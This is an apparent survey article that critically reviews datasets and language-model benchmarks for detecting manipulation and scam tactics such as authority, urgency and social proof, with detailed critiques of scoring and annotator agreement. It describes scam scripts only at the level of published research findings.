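The five models tested here mostly missed what the annotators had labelled. Claude found 34% of the category labels in Polish. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues call the models "highly accurate" when they do flag something, but only 65% of the categories Claude named were correct, and fewer than half of the techniques. Newer models have since replaced the commercial ones in the test.

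The two-step procedure makes urgency especially hard to label. To label "reply by noon" as unavailability, a model must first classify the dialogue as containing "context modification", which the taxonomy defines as changing the setting of information without changing the information itself. Few people would describe a deadline that way. The models did worst on the context category, with a mean F1 of 0.07, but this doesn't show that they failed to detect deadlines, since they may have detected them and classified them under a more obvious category.

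For the other two tactics, authority and social norms, the results give only an upper bound, since no model scored above 0.62 on any category. Claude scored 0.62 on appeals to emotion, but a program that always answered yes would have scored 0.87, because almost 77% of the dialogues contained such an appeal.

### Finding the words and explaining them

In *From Detection to Explanation*, a student workshop paper at the language-processing conference EACL, Markiewicz, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) asked models to mark the words that carried a technique and explain their choice. They used 238 of the Polish dialogues and 11 emotional techniques, such as guilt, shame and fear, but not authority, social proof or urgency. One of three psychologists with doctorates reviewed each dialogue, correcting the earlier annotators' spans and adding missing ones.

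The models first named the techniques in a dialogue. For each correct answer, they then had to copy out the words that used the technique. Markiewicz and colleagues scored the two steps separately and together, with F1 averaged over cases:

| Model | Naming the techniques | Finding the words, given a correct technique | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.382 | 0.631 | 0.276 |
| o4-mini | 0.485 | 0.616 | 0.201 |
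| GPT-4o | 0.220 | 0.666 | 0.145 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.509 | 0.142 |
| o3 | 0.513 | 0.634 | 0.083 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.088 | 0.552 | 0.042 |

Recognising the technique was harder for the models than finding the relevant words, which they usually got roughly right once they had the right technique. The combined score for o3 looks wrong. For most of the models, the combined score in the third column is close to the product of the first two columns, as expected, but for o3 the product is about 0.33, four times the published figure. This discrepancy, which the paper's discussion doesn't address, casts doubt on its conclusion that Claude was clearly the best at the combined task.

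All these scores probably overstate the models' performance, because the researchers kept only dialogues in which at least one model had already identified a technique correctly. Every dialogue also contained a technique, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would falsely detect guilt-tripping in an ordinary conversation.

Four annotators then compared explanations from Claude, GPT-4o, Llama and Mixtral, two at a time. In one dialogue, a speaker tries to get someone to put down a knife by saying "I can love you", and the models had to explain why this used the power of the word "love". The annotators chose Claude's explanation in 36% of comparisons, twice as often as the next model's, although some models appeared in more pairs than others. In 81% of the pairs with a clear winner, the annotators had also rated the preferred explanation as more complete. They had rated it as easier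 to understand in only 54%, perhaps because all the explanations were easy to understand and a tie counted as zero.

The annotators saw explanations only for correct detections. Users of such a tool would also see explanations for false alarms, and a complete, fluent explanation might convince them that an innocent remark was manipulative.

### Manipulation in films and on *Survivor*

The film dialogues in SITT come from MentalManip, a dataset of about 4,000 two-person conversations that Yuxin Wang and colleagues released in 2024. Annotators judged whether each conversation contained mental manipulation and, if so, which of 11 techniques the manipulator used and which of five vulnerabilities, such as naivety or dependency, the victim showed. Each label applies to a whole conversation.

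The techniques labelled in MentalManip are mostly ways of dominating someone or avoiding blame, including denial, intimidation, shaming and playing the victim. None corresponds to authority, urgency or social proof. The nearest is "persuasion or seduction", which groups charm, emotional appeals and logical reasoning together. A detector trained on MentalManip might therefore recognise bullying by a partner but miss a scammer posing as a bank official.

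MentalManip comes in two versions, one with only the labels all annotators agreed on and the other with labels decided by majority vote. In *Explainable Detection of Implicit Influential Patterns in Conversations via Data Augmentation*, Abdidizaji, Kowsher and colleagues (2025) tried to make better use of these labels by first identifying the manipulative lines. They ran a reasoning model ten times on each conversation to find those lines, and a second model summarised the ten answers. They fine-tuned a Llama model to reproduce the result, then froze those weights and trained additional ones to classify the conversation as manipulative or not.

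Their published table compares the new method with the original fine-tuned model on the unanimous labels. The F1 column is misleading, however, because for the original model it only repeats the accuracy. The last column below gives a true F1 for both, and the first row assumes that 69% of the conversations are manipulative, which is about right because an untrained Llama 2 that flagged nearly everything had a precision of 0.69:

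| Model | Accuracy | Published F1 | F1 from precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "manipulative" | 0.69 | – | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 13B, original fine-tuning | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, two-phase fine-tuning | 0.826 | 0.881 | 0.88 |

A much smaller model did improve accuracy, but the gain in F1 is five points rather than eleven, and the original model was barely better than a program that calls every conversation manipulative. The best version of the new method, based on Llama 3.1 8B, named the techniques with only 35.7% accuracy.

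The line-level labels deserve some caution. People had labelled only whole conversations, and although Abdidizaji and colleagues checked a sample of the line labels by hand and report high accuracy, they give no figure. Training on the labelled lines improved the yes-or-no scores, but this doesn't show that the right lines were labelled.

Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) objected in *SELF-PERCEPT* that films follow stock plots and that MentalManip has only two speakers per conversation. Their dataset, MultiManip, has 220 three-person conversations from transcripts of *Survivor*, a reality show whose contestants vote each other out. They used Llama 3.1 70B to search the transcripts for suitable passages, and five students labelled each one with the same 11 techniques or as not manipulative. About half of the conversations are manipulative, a far higher share than in everyday talk. The contestants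 also expect to be manipulated, unlike most people who answer the phone.

Khanna and colleagues had GPT-4o first list what each speaker said and did, including signs of tension such as a sigh, and then infer the speakers' attitudes and name any manipulation technique. They based this method on the psychological theory that people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour. They report that GPT-4o's macro-F1 for whole conversations was 0.37 with this method, compared with 0.34 when asked for step-by-step reasoning and 0.16 with plain instructions.

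The two-stage method's published F1 looks too high for its precision of 0.31 and recall of 0.20. If all three measures are averages over the same labels, F1 can't exceed the mean of precision and recall, which is about 0.26. Either the researchers averaged F1 differently or there is a mistake. The accuracy of 0.42 may not be impressive. If it is the share of conversations answered entirely correctly, a program that always answered "not manipulative" would have scored about 0.5.

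### Five readers of the same text

The clearest evidence about human disagreement comes from *IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), by the group behind SITT. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 to write Polish scenes in which someone tries to influence a teenager. After human editing, the dataset has 1,021 texts, 621 of them dialogues. A teenager (aged 18 or 19), a parent, a teacher, a psychologist and a communication expert each labelled every text, choosing from 20 techniques that include authority and "everyone knows it" but not urgency.

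In one dialogue, a mother tells her son Kuba not to wear ripped jeans to school. He replies that everyone wears them. She points to a smartly dressed classmate and says that their family has always cared about appearance. Two of the annotators gave these labels:

| Technique | Teenager | Communication expert |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory regret | yes | yes |
| That's how we do it here | yes | yes |
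| Fear and anxiety | yes | no |
| Similarity | yes | no |
| Everyone knows it | no | yes |

The two annotators agree on two of the five techniques that either marked, so their Jaccard similarity (the number of shared techniques divided by the number marked by at least one annotator) is 0.40. That is slightly higher than the average of 0.359 for all pairs of annotators in the dataset.

The expert's comment explains that "everyone knows it" refers to Kuba, who is resisting the pressure. The mother's remark about the classmate is arguably social proof too, since it uses a similar boy as an example. But the label covers the whole text and doesn't record who used the technique. A warning system trained on such labels might correctly detect social proof but attribute it to the wrong person.

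Agreement also depended on the question. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.414 for how visible the influence was and 0.143 for how serious the consequences would be. Kappa was 0.914 for whether the target gave in, but Szczęsny and colleagues excluded the "hard to assess" answers, which made up about 40% of all annotation records, so this figure covers only cases where annotators thought the text made the outcome clear.

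*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) tested the consistency of the same 25 annotators by giving each of them 30 texts at the start and the same 30 again after about 175 others. Agreement between annotators on the techniques hardly changed, with an alpha of 0.319 in the first round and 0.327 in the second. Annotators agreed with their own earlier labels at an average alpha of only 0.442. Psychologists and communication experts agreed more than the rest, both with each other (0.405 against 0.286 in the second round) and with their own earlier labels (0.514 against 0.394).

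The same person often gives a different answer a few weeks later, so much of the disagreement between people doesn't come from settled views. Annotators kept 74.5% of their original labels for flattery but only 40.8% for liking. Some had probably learned to tell similar techniques apart, since they often replaced liking with the more specific "labeling", which means telling someone that they have a quality so that they will live up to it.

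### How agreement affects a score

Researchers have measured agreement in so many ways that a ranking of the datasets would be misleading:

| Dataset | What people labelled | Annotators per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostage negotiations (Gilbert) | Principles in each utterance | 3 | kappa 0.41, then 0.78 |
| MultiManip (Khanna and colleagues) | Techniques in a conversation | 5 | kappa 0.429 |
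| IMPACTeen (Szczęsny and colleagues) | Techniques in a text | 5 | Jaccard 0.359 |
| IMPACTeen texts labelled twice (Markiewicz and colleagues) | Techniques in a text | 5 | alpha 0.319, then 0.327 |

Some agreement measures, such as Jaccard similarity, don't correct for chance. Still, trained annotators agreed only modestly, except in the second round of the hostage project. Single texts aren't reliably easier to label than dialogues, since Shi and colleagues reported kappas as low as 0.40 for some labels in *Lumen*.

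A single average can also hide low agreement on some labels. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), two experts labelled persuasion techniques in 53 chatbot replies. Their kappa was 0.847 with all decisions pooled but 0.597 with each technique weighted equally, so the experts presumably agreed less on the rarer techniques.

If two annotators each mark 120 of 1,000 utterances as persuasive, close to the rate in the hostage negotiations, a kappa of 0.41 means that they have only about 58 marked utterances in common. Scored against the other's labels, either annotator would get an F1 of 0.48. With a kappa of 0.78, they would share about 97 utterances and the F1 would be 0.81. A detector as good as a second trained annotator could therefore score 0.48 or 0.81, depending on how well the codebook worked. An F1 of 0.45 might be nearly human performance where kappa is 0.41, but poor where it is 0.78.

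Most dataset builders combine several people's answers, which removes some of the noise. But if only two of five people notice a technique, a majority label marks it as absent, and a detector that flags it is counted as raising a false alarm. MultiManip's labels are even less reliable, because Khanna and colleagues used whichever label got the most votes, even without a majority, so a model can be marked wrong for agreeing with most of the annotators. The mean agreement score was 1.8 out of five annotators for accusation and 1.78 for feigned innocence.

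Removing disputed cases raises a detector's scores, but a detector in use has to handle ambiguous conversations too. The two-phase Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.826 accuracy on MentalManip's unanimous labels and 0.781 on the majority labels. When Markiewicz and colleagues tested language models on the IMPACTeen texts, they dropped 71 of the 871 test texts because those had no majority label. When they instead accepted any technique that two annotators had chosen, they kept all but two of the texts, and the models did much worse.

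On the majority labels, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.38 with instructions alone, 0.52 with labelled examples from the annotators' first round, and 0.54 with 30 labelled examples from their second. Markiewicz and colleagues take the rise from 0.52 to 0.54 as a sign that the annotators had improved. But the researchers held a question-and-answer session after the first round, so the later examples may simply follow the same conventions as the test labels.

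The model's score of 0.54 is well above the average of 0.359 between two annotators, but this doesn't show that it outperformed people. The model was scored against the majority of five annotators, which is steadier than one person's opinion, and the hardest texts had been removed. An earlier DeepSeek model had also written the scenes, which may have made the techniques easier for its successor to recognise. A fairer test would score each annotator against the majority of the other four, then score the model against the same four people. Anyone could run this test, because Szczęsny and colleagues have released every annotator's labels.

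## PreScam and the order of tactics in real scams

Film dialogues, reality television and scenes written by a language model can contain manipulation, but they don't show real scammers at work. Real scam conversations are hard to collect. Victims rarely record them and may be too embarrassed to share them (Wood, Kepkowski and colleagues, *An analysis of scam baiting calls*, 2023).

Many victims do later describe what happened. The Better Business Bureau (BBB), a North American non-profit that handles complaints about businesses, runs Scam Tracker, a public website where people report scams in their own words. BBB (2026) says it published more than 146,000 reports there in 2025. A group based mainly at the University of Notre Dame has made two labelled datasets from such reports, the first of whole reports and the second of conversations rebuilt from them.

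### Nine techniques in scam reports

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PsyScam*, collected reports from Scam Tracker and five other websites and labelled 1,126 of them with nine psychological techniques. Six of these come from Cialdini. The other three are fear and intimidation, "phantom riches" (the promise of a large gain) and "pretext and trust" (a made-up story or personal detail that makes the sender seem credible). Each of the three tactics has a label:

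| Tactic | Label | Example in *PsyScam* |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Authority and impersonation | "Person claimed to be calling for Finance America" |
| Urgency | Urgency and scarcity | "We are currently in urgent need of 100 employees" |
| Social proof | Social proof | "Your resume has been recommended by many online recruitment companies" |

The urgency label is narrower than in some earlier schemes because threats have their own label. In one text message in the dataset, a scammer posing as a Florida toll service gives the driver 24 hours to pay or lose their licence. Ma and colleagues label the deadline as urgency and the threat as fear. The urgency label still covers scarcity too, and its example in the table sets no deadline. The social-proof example is also doubtful, since a recommendation from recruitment companies is closer to an expert's endorsement than to information about what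 other people do.

A language model first named the techniques in each report and copied out the words that showed them. Its recall was 0.77, which means it missed nearly one in four techniques, although Ma and colleagues write that it rarely missed a relevant one. Its precision was 0.59. Three graduate researchers then checked its answers, mostly judging the model's suggestions rather than searching for techniques from scratch. This removes false alarms but probably leaves many of the misses.

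Of the 730 reports that quote the scammer directly, 547 (75%) contain appeals to authority and only 19 (under 3%) contain appeals to social proof. Ma and colleagues attribute this to scammers' preference for simple, effective techniques. The imbalance may also depend on which scams people report and which lines they quote.

A fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier had an F1 of 0.87 for labelling whole reports, and a classifier that used only word frequencies had 0.86. Much of the evidence is therefore probably in the vocabulary, some of which is the victim's own ("claimed to be calling for"). GPT-4.1-mini, which newer models have replaced, scored 0.77 zero-shot. These appear to be micro-F1 scores, which depend mostly on the common labels, so they are almost no evidence of how well the classifiers detect social proof.

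### From complaint to conversation

A label on a whole report doesn't record when the scammer used a tactic. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PreScam*, tried to recover the sequence. They started with Scam Tracker reports from February 2024 to November 2025 and discarded most of them:

| Step | Reports left |
|---|---|
| Download the reports | 177,989 |
| Keep those in which GPT-4o-mini finds repeated exchanges between scammer and victim | 25,402 |
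| Keep those with at least two rounds of engagement | 13,007 |
| Remove empty or malformed results | 11,573 |

The first filter accepted chat logs and any report that described several interactions over time, so many of the "conversations" are victims' recollections of what someone said. Victims usually know that it was a scam when they write the report, and they may leave out small talk that seemed harmless or remember the pressure as stronger than it was. People who never realised they had been scammed don't file reports.

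A second language model, MiniMax-2.5, divided each story into three stages. Initial contact is a short summary of how the scammer reached the victim. Engagement is a list of rounds, each with a summary of what the scammer did, the victim's response if reported, the exact words from the report, and one or more technique labels. Termination is a short summary of how the scam ended. Sun and colleagues call this structure a "scam kill chain", after computer security models that split a cyberattack into stages. They kept most of the labels from *PsyScam* but shortened "authority and impersonation" to "authority" and widened reciprocity into "evoking social norms", which also covers appeals to kindness.

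They print part of one report as an example. The victim writes that a woman texted to say "my bank account will be suspended within 24 hrs" unless the victim verified it through a link. The message "looked official and used my bank's name", and the victim clicked out of fear that the bank would freeze the account. In the table below, the first round of engagement follows that example and the rest is invented to complete the sequence:

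| Stage | Scammer | Victim | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial contact | Phones and introduces herself as a fraud officer at the victim's bank | | None |
| Engagement, round 1 | Says the account will be suspended soon unless the victim verifies their identity through a link | Clicks the link | Urgency and scarcity; fear and intimidation; pretext and trust |
| Engagement, round 2 | Says the victim has nearly finished the security check they agreed to, and asks for a code | Sends the code | Consistency |
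| Engagement, round 3 | Says the police want the savings moved to a "safe account" today | Agrees to move them | Authority; urgency and scarcity |
| Termination | Stops replying | Loses $900 | None |

The first round has no authority label, even though the text message used the bank's name. The scheme's "pretext and trust" label covers stories that make a source credible, and its definition of authority also mentions trust in credible people, so a scammer posing as a bank could get either label or both. The caller's introduction is the clearest claim to authority in the invented part, but it has no label because only engagement rounds get labels. The summary also changes "within 24 hrs" to "soon". The dataset keeps the exact words in a separate field, but the models in the prediction experiments seem to have received only the summaries.

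MiniMax also had to label every engagement round with at least one technique. If an action had none, MiniMax was instructed to merge it into a neighbouring round or move it to another stage. Sun and colleagues give an example of such a rejected action, in which the scammer only sends a message with a link. This rule makes the sequences tidy, but it removes the ordinary turns that a detector would mostly see, so the dataset can't be used to measure how often a detector would find urgency in a turn that has none.

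The rebuilt conversations are also short, averaging 3.87 rounds of engagement, whereas scammers in the calls Wood and colleagues studied spoke about 45 times per call. One round in PreScam may represent a single text message or weeks of chatting.

MiniMax checked the structure of its own output against eight questions, such as whether each label was correct and whether the rounds were in order. Three doctoral-level reviewers then compared 200 results from before and after this step without knowing which was which. They scored four qualities from 0 to 2, and the average total rose from 7.10 to 7.37 out of 8. Technique labels scored lowest, averaging 1.60 after the revision, compared with 1.96 for the division into rounds. One reviewer gave them an average of only 1.38, so the reviewers evidently differed on what counts as correct. The reviewers also judged existing labels rather than choosing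 their own, and Sun and colleagues don't report how often people labelling the rounds independently would choose the same techniques.

### Which tactics go with which scams

Employment scams make up 31.6% of the conversations in PreScam and phishing 12.3%, with the rest spread over 18 other categories. The mix matters because different scams use different tactics. Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, started from the same 177,989 reports, trained a classifier to label techniques in whole reports and sorted the scams into six groups:

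| Kind of scam | Main techniques |
|---|---|
| Posing as a government agency, court or the police | Authority; fear and intimidation |
| Posing as a bank, shop or technology company | Credibility (the new name for pretext and trust) |
| Fake prizes, grants, investments and bargains | Phantom riches |
| Threats to release private photos or data | Fear and intimidation |
| Fake jobs | Phantom riches; consistency |
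| Fake romances, charities and relatives in trouble | Evoking social norms |

In government and legal scams, authority and fear each appeared in more than 70% of reports, while social proof was rare. Ma and colleagues suggest that social proof doesn't fit well with threats. That makes sense, because someone who believes the police are about to arrest them has little reason to care what other people do. Neither urgency nor social proof is the main technique in any group. For urgency, this may only be because scammers of all kinds use it.

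Scammers used at least two techniques in 75.55% of the reports. Among the 6,050 reports with a usable loss figure, each additional technique was associated with a 26% higher expected loss (95% confidence interval 10% to 45%), after adjusting for the kind of scam and the length of the report. More tactics may persuade people to pay more, but longer contact also gives scammers time to use more tactics and make more requests.

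### What comes first

Sun and colleagues list stage-specific patterns among their findings, but they publish no counts of techniques by stage. Initial contact and termination have no labels, so techniques cannot be counted for those stages. Counts by engagement round could show whether urgency increases towards the end. Until someone publishes them, the evidence about order has to come from smaller studies of real exchanges.

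Wood and colleagues transcribed 341 calls, about 90 hours in total, that "scam baiters" had posted on YouTube. Scam baiters pretend to be victims to waste a scammer's time, so the scammer's side of the call is genuine. The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model to what the scammers said. This kind of model represents each call as a series of a few unseen stages, each with its typical topics, and estimates which stage each utterance probably belongs to. The stages matched what the researchers had noticed when reading the transcripts, which suggests that the scammers were following scripts.

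In the most common script, the caller first posed as an official of the Social Security Administration or a similar body. He then described an investigation into drug smuggling or money laundering under the victim's social security number, and said he wanted to prove the victim innocent. Finally, he offered a quick way out for a fee, but only if the victim acted during the call. Authority therefore came first, and urgency came with the demand for money. The researchers found no social proof, although they mention an earlier study of phone scams in which it was common. Scam baiters deliberately drag calls out, so the order of the stages is more reliable than their length.

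Rental scams follow a different order. Van Der Zee, Clayton and Anderson (2019), in *The gift of the gab*, posed as tenants and answered fake flat advertisements on the British pages of the classifieds site Craigslist. They coded 183 emails from scammers in 44 conversations:

| Tactic | Share of emails | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 42.1% | 84.1% |
| Scarcity, including time pressure | 30.6% | 70.5% |
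| Social proof | 7.7% | 25.0% |

On average, the scammers first mentioned an advance payment between their second and third emails, so roughly half of their emails came after it. They often used authority to support the demand itself. One supposed landlord, for example, said her solicitor required proof of funds. They could also use social proof to answer a doubt. One scammer complained of having already explained the process, then added that the previous tenant had also paid before viewing "and there wasn't any problem". This pattern was partly a result of the researchers' rules, which had them hesitate twice after each request for money before refusing.

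Social proof appeared in a quarter of these conversations, far more often than in *PsyScam*, but a victim summarising the exchange for Scam Tracker might well leave out one sentence about a previous tenant. The table also shows that the results depend on whether emails or whole conversations are counted. Looking only at single emails would suggest that fewer than half of rental scams use authority, although most do at some point.

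In romance scams, authority can appear long before any demand. *Tainted Love* (2023), a review of research on online romance fraud, describes a three-stage model by Shaari and colleagues. In the first stage, the scammer is formal and polite and mentions a successful career to win the victim's trust. The second stage strengthens the relationship, and by the third the victim is "hooked". Other scammers in the review posed as soldiers to gain trust. A detector that flagged authority only in orders and threats would miss these early claims. A detector based on a fixed order of authority, urgency and payment would fit the social security script much better than the rental one.

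### Predicting when a scam is about to end

Sun and colleagues set models two tasks. In the first, a model receives the initial contact and the rounds so far, and scores from 0 to 1 how likely the scammer's next move is to begin the termination stage. A high score is meant as a warning. Neither task requires the model to identify the tactic in the current turn.

PreScam evaluates the scores in three ways, including AUC and AUPR. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen point just before termination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen earlier point, so 50% is no better than guessing. AUPR summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Random scores would get an AUPR of roughly 26% if each conversation has one point just before termination and about four points in total.

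The third measure, alert time, is the number of steps between the first alarm and termination. To make methods comparable, the researchers set each method's alarm threshold so that it raises an alarm at 10% of the earlier points. Suppose a model has a threshold of 0.6 and gives scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 after the four rounds before termination. The first alarm comes after the third round, two steps before termination, so the alert time is 2.

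| Method | AUC (%) | AUPR (%) | Alert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn number only | 77.6 | 53.3 | 1.76 |
| Word frequencies with logistic regression | 81.1 | 61.6 | 1.58 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 83.4 | 65.6 | 1.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, zero-shot | 69.9 | 47.3 | 1.74 |
| Qwen3-235B, zero-shot | 68.7 | 45.2 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 67.4 | 44.9 | 1.80 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, zero-shot | 63.3 | 41.9 | 2.03 |

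The baseline that uses only the turn number does surprisingly well because most of the rebuilt conversations have three to five rounds, so the first round is almost never the last. A program can learn this without using the text. BERT improves on the baseline by only 5.8 points of AUC, and some of that gain may come from recognising familiar scripts. The researchers kept each report entirely in the training set or the test set, but two victims of the same scam can file separate reports, which could put the same script in both sets. In *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, Ma and colleagues linked more than 30% of incidents to wider campaigns through shared phone numbers, email addresses, domains or IP addresses, although unrelated scammers may also share a web host.

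All four zero-shot models did worse than the turn counter. Sun and colleagues conclude that current models struggle to track how a scam escalates, but the comparison is weak evidence for this because the trained systems had learned how long these reconstructions tend to be and the zero-shot models had not. A model could understand a scam well without knowing that MiniMax usually divides a victim's story into about four rounds. Newer models have also replaced all four, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

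Alert time is even harder to interpret. According to the paper's appendix, the correct answer is yes only when the next move begins termination. A perfect detector would therefore raise its alarm one step before the end and have an alert time of 1. Any longer alert time comes from alarms that count as errors under AUC and AUPR, which may be why Grok has both the lowest AUC and the longest alert time. Yet for someone trying to protect a victim, an alarm two rounds early could be better than one at the last moment.

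It is also unclear what the alarm would warn of. The researchers describe termination as, for example, the point at which the scammer asks for money. But they instructed MiniMax to give the final result, such as the victim losing money, the victim realising it was a scam, or the scammer disappearing. In the invented bank example, the scammer asks for the savings in round 3 and termination is the loss that follows, so an alarm one step before termination would come after the victim had agreed to pay.

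### Predicting the scammer's next moves

In the second task, models had to predict all of the scammer's remaining actions in the conversation. The prediction began once a RoBERTa classifier, which Sun and colleagues had trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels, judged that the conversation looked like a scam. Each model either could predict any number of actions or was given the number that remained.

The action hit rate is the share of the scammer's later actions that appear somewhere in the prediction. The technique hit rate is the same for labels. If the scammer went on to use authority, urgency and fear, and the model's prediction contained urgency, fear and liking, the technique hit rate would be two out of three. GPT-4o-mini decided what counted as a match. All scores are zero-shot and in percent:

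| Model | Actions, free length | Techniques, free length | Actions, number given | Techniques, number given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.36 | 53.76 | 63.93 | 43.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.80 | 60.43 | 63.57 | 49.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.80 | 55.59 | 52.52 | 46.43 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 71.84 | 58.23 | 57.53 | 50.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.15 | 57.55 | 40.45 | 45.63 |

The best technique hit rate, 60.43%, is a form of recall, so a prediction that listed all nine techniques would score 100%. This scoring probably raised DeepSeek's hit rate, because when it could write any number of actions, only 54% of them matched anything the scammer did. Every model's hit rates fell when it was told how many actions to write.

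PreScam also reports no baseline for predicting techniques. If authority, fear and urgency are as common in its data as in many of the scams above, a program that always predicted those three might score close to 60%. Because there are so few labels, a model can also name the right technique without foreseeing how the scam will unfold. In tech-support scams, GPT-4o-mini recovered 45% of the techniques but only 28% of the actions when given the number to predict. PreScam doesn't report separate scores for authority, urgency or social proof.

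A human reviewer checked GPT-4o-mini's judgments on 199 actions and agreed with 92% of them (kappa 0.774), which supports the action hit rates. No reviewer checked how well it identified the techniques, which are also the least reliable labels in the dataset. Newer models have replaced all five models tested.

### Scams without honest conversations

Every conversation in PreScam comes from a scam report. A false alarm in the termination task is therefore a warning that comes too early in a scam, and the 10% false-alarm rate at which Sun and colleagues set their thresholds doesn't predict how often a detector would interrupt a genuine call from a bank. The classifier that chose where prediction should begin was also trained without honest conversations. At the strict threshold they used, it marked 76.5% of the partial conversations as probable scams.

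Scam Tracker can't supply honest conversations, because people don't report ordinary calls with their bank. Researchers would have to find them elsewhere and put them through the same pipeline. Otherwise, a classifier might learn to distinguish victims' complaints from call transcripts rather than scams from honest calls. Other researchers have simulated both kinds of conversation. The honest examples should include conversations with real landlords, who also ask for deposits and may mention a solicitor or other people interested in the flat.

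## Scam detectors tested on whole conversations

Like PreScam, most other collections of scam conversations contain no honest ones. Researchers describe their work on these collections as "detection", but the tasks range from predicting whether a victim gives in to identifying which kind of scam a bank's customer has met. Of five such projects from 2026, only two measured false alarms on honest conversations, and none measured how well a detector finds authority, urgency or social proof.

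### Predicting whether the victim gives in

Lochstampfor and Roy (2026), in *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection*, introduced COVA, a set of 3,201 invented scam conversations aimed at people aged 65 to 85. They call these smishing, which means phishing by text message, but the conversations simulate phone calls. In their printed example, the victim answers, "This is Helen, who's this?"

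Two copies of Qwen 2.5 14B, a fairly small open-weight model, wrote each conversation. One played the scammer, with instructions covering the type of scam, a cover story, the amount to ask for, how much urgency to apply and what the scammer already knew about the victim. The other played the victim, with a given age, level of trust and awareness of scams, and an outcome to aim for. They took turns, each seeing the whole conversation so far. Lochstampfor and Roy had first tried Claude, but its safety training kept it from playing a scammer adequately. The urgency setting could serve as a rough label for a whole conversation, but the classifiers were used to predict how the conversation ended.

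The paper gives a total of 25,643 turns and an average of 16.2 per conversation, but that total spread over 3,201 conversations averages only 8.0. The printed example numbers each speaker's contribution as a separate turn, which fits the average of 16.2. The total is about half what that average implies, so it probably counts exchanges or only one speaker's turns. If every contribution is counted, COVA has roughly 52,000 turns.

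A program first labelled the outcomes by matching phrases and made many mistakes, such as counting "I don't have my credit card right now" as compliance. In an audit, Lochstampfor and Roy changed 49.8% of the labels, confirmed 40.3% and left the rest alone because the evidence was too weak. This audit was also automated, with better rules for negation and more weight on the last few turns. People checked only 28 conversations and agreed with the new label in over 90% of them. The 49.8% therefore mostly measures how often the two sets of rules disagree.

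The classifiers had to choose between three outcomes: the victim complied, engaged without fully committing, or refused. Lochstampfor and Roy later repeated the experiment on COVA-X, a set of 10,985 conversations that they describe in *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection* (2026). The scores below are for whole conversations, and the first row is a program that always gives the most common answer:

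| Model | COVA accuracy | COVA macro-F1 | COVA-X accuracy | COVA-X macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common outcome | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| XGBoost with word frequencies | 0.725 | 0.691 | 0.784 | 0.756 |
| DistilBERT, end of the conversation | 0.698 | 0.674 | 0.775 | 0.763 |
| Longformer, whole conversation | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.797 | 0.779 |

XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its inputs here were the frequencies of words and word pairs, plus 28 hand-made features such as the number of turns. DistilBERT and Longformer are pretrained language models. DistilBERT can process only 512 tokens (words or word fragments), so it received only the end of any longer conversation, while Longformer could process the whole conversation.

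On the smaller dataset, the simpler method, XGBoost, outperformed DistilBERT and Longformer. Lochstampfor and Roy attribute this to the shortage of training data and DistilBERT's limited input, but the input limit can't explain why Longformer, which accepts longer text, did no better than DistilBERT. The labels may also have helped XGBoost, because they came from phrase-matching rules that a phrase-counting classifier can partly relearn. XGBoost's most useful terms included "hang up" and "be aware".

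Longformer came first on COVA-X, ahead of XGBoost by 14 conversations out of 1,099. Lochstampfor and Roy take this as direct confirmation that Longformer had needed more data, but they had also rewritten the prompts, varied the victims and changed the labelling, so the size of the dataset is only one possible cause. They list separating these effects as future work. DistilBERT had a slightly higher F1 on compliance and XGBoost on refusal, although they write that Longformer had the best F1 on every outcome.

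COVA-X also introduced a possible shortcut for classifiers. Each type of scam had five victims, and Lochstampfor and Roy instructed the one called Carol to reject the scammer quickly and the one called George to recognise the scam. Victims tend to give their names on the phone, so if the names stayed in the transcripts, a classifier could learn to predict refusal from the names Carol and George.

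The quality of the new labels is hard to judge. Lochstampfor and Roy report correcting only 3.9% of them, a "12.7×" improvement on COVA, but a later version of the audit raised 5,734 more queries, which they have not yet resolved. If each query concerned a different conversation, the queries would cover more than half the dataset. Some of the text is also odd. About 1,060 calls from supposed officials, Medicare staff or kidnappers still open as if a grandchild were calling, and automatic checks flagged 46.5% of the fake-kidnapping calls for faults such as repetition.

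Even with perfect labels, these scores would not measure how well the models tell scams from honest calls, because every conversation tested is a scam. The models also read each conversation to its end, when a warning would come too late.

### A detector with a running summary

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) did include honest conversations. Its benchmark, ConScamBench-278, has 128 scams and 150 honest conversations. Of the scams, 110 came from public scam reports, anti-fraud archives and scam-baiting forums, and ChatGPT wrote the other 18. They cover eight types, including fake jobs, gift cards and "wrong number" messages that turn into friendships.

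Their detector uses separate prompts to the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 for different tasks. One prompt checks every incoming message for a link, phone number or email address. If it finds any, other prompts look up whether the contact details belong to the company the sender claims to represent, and judge that message on its own.

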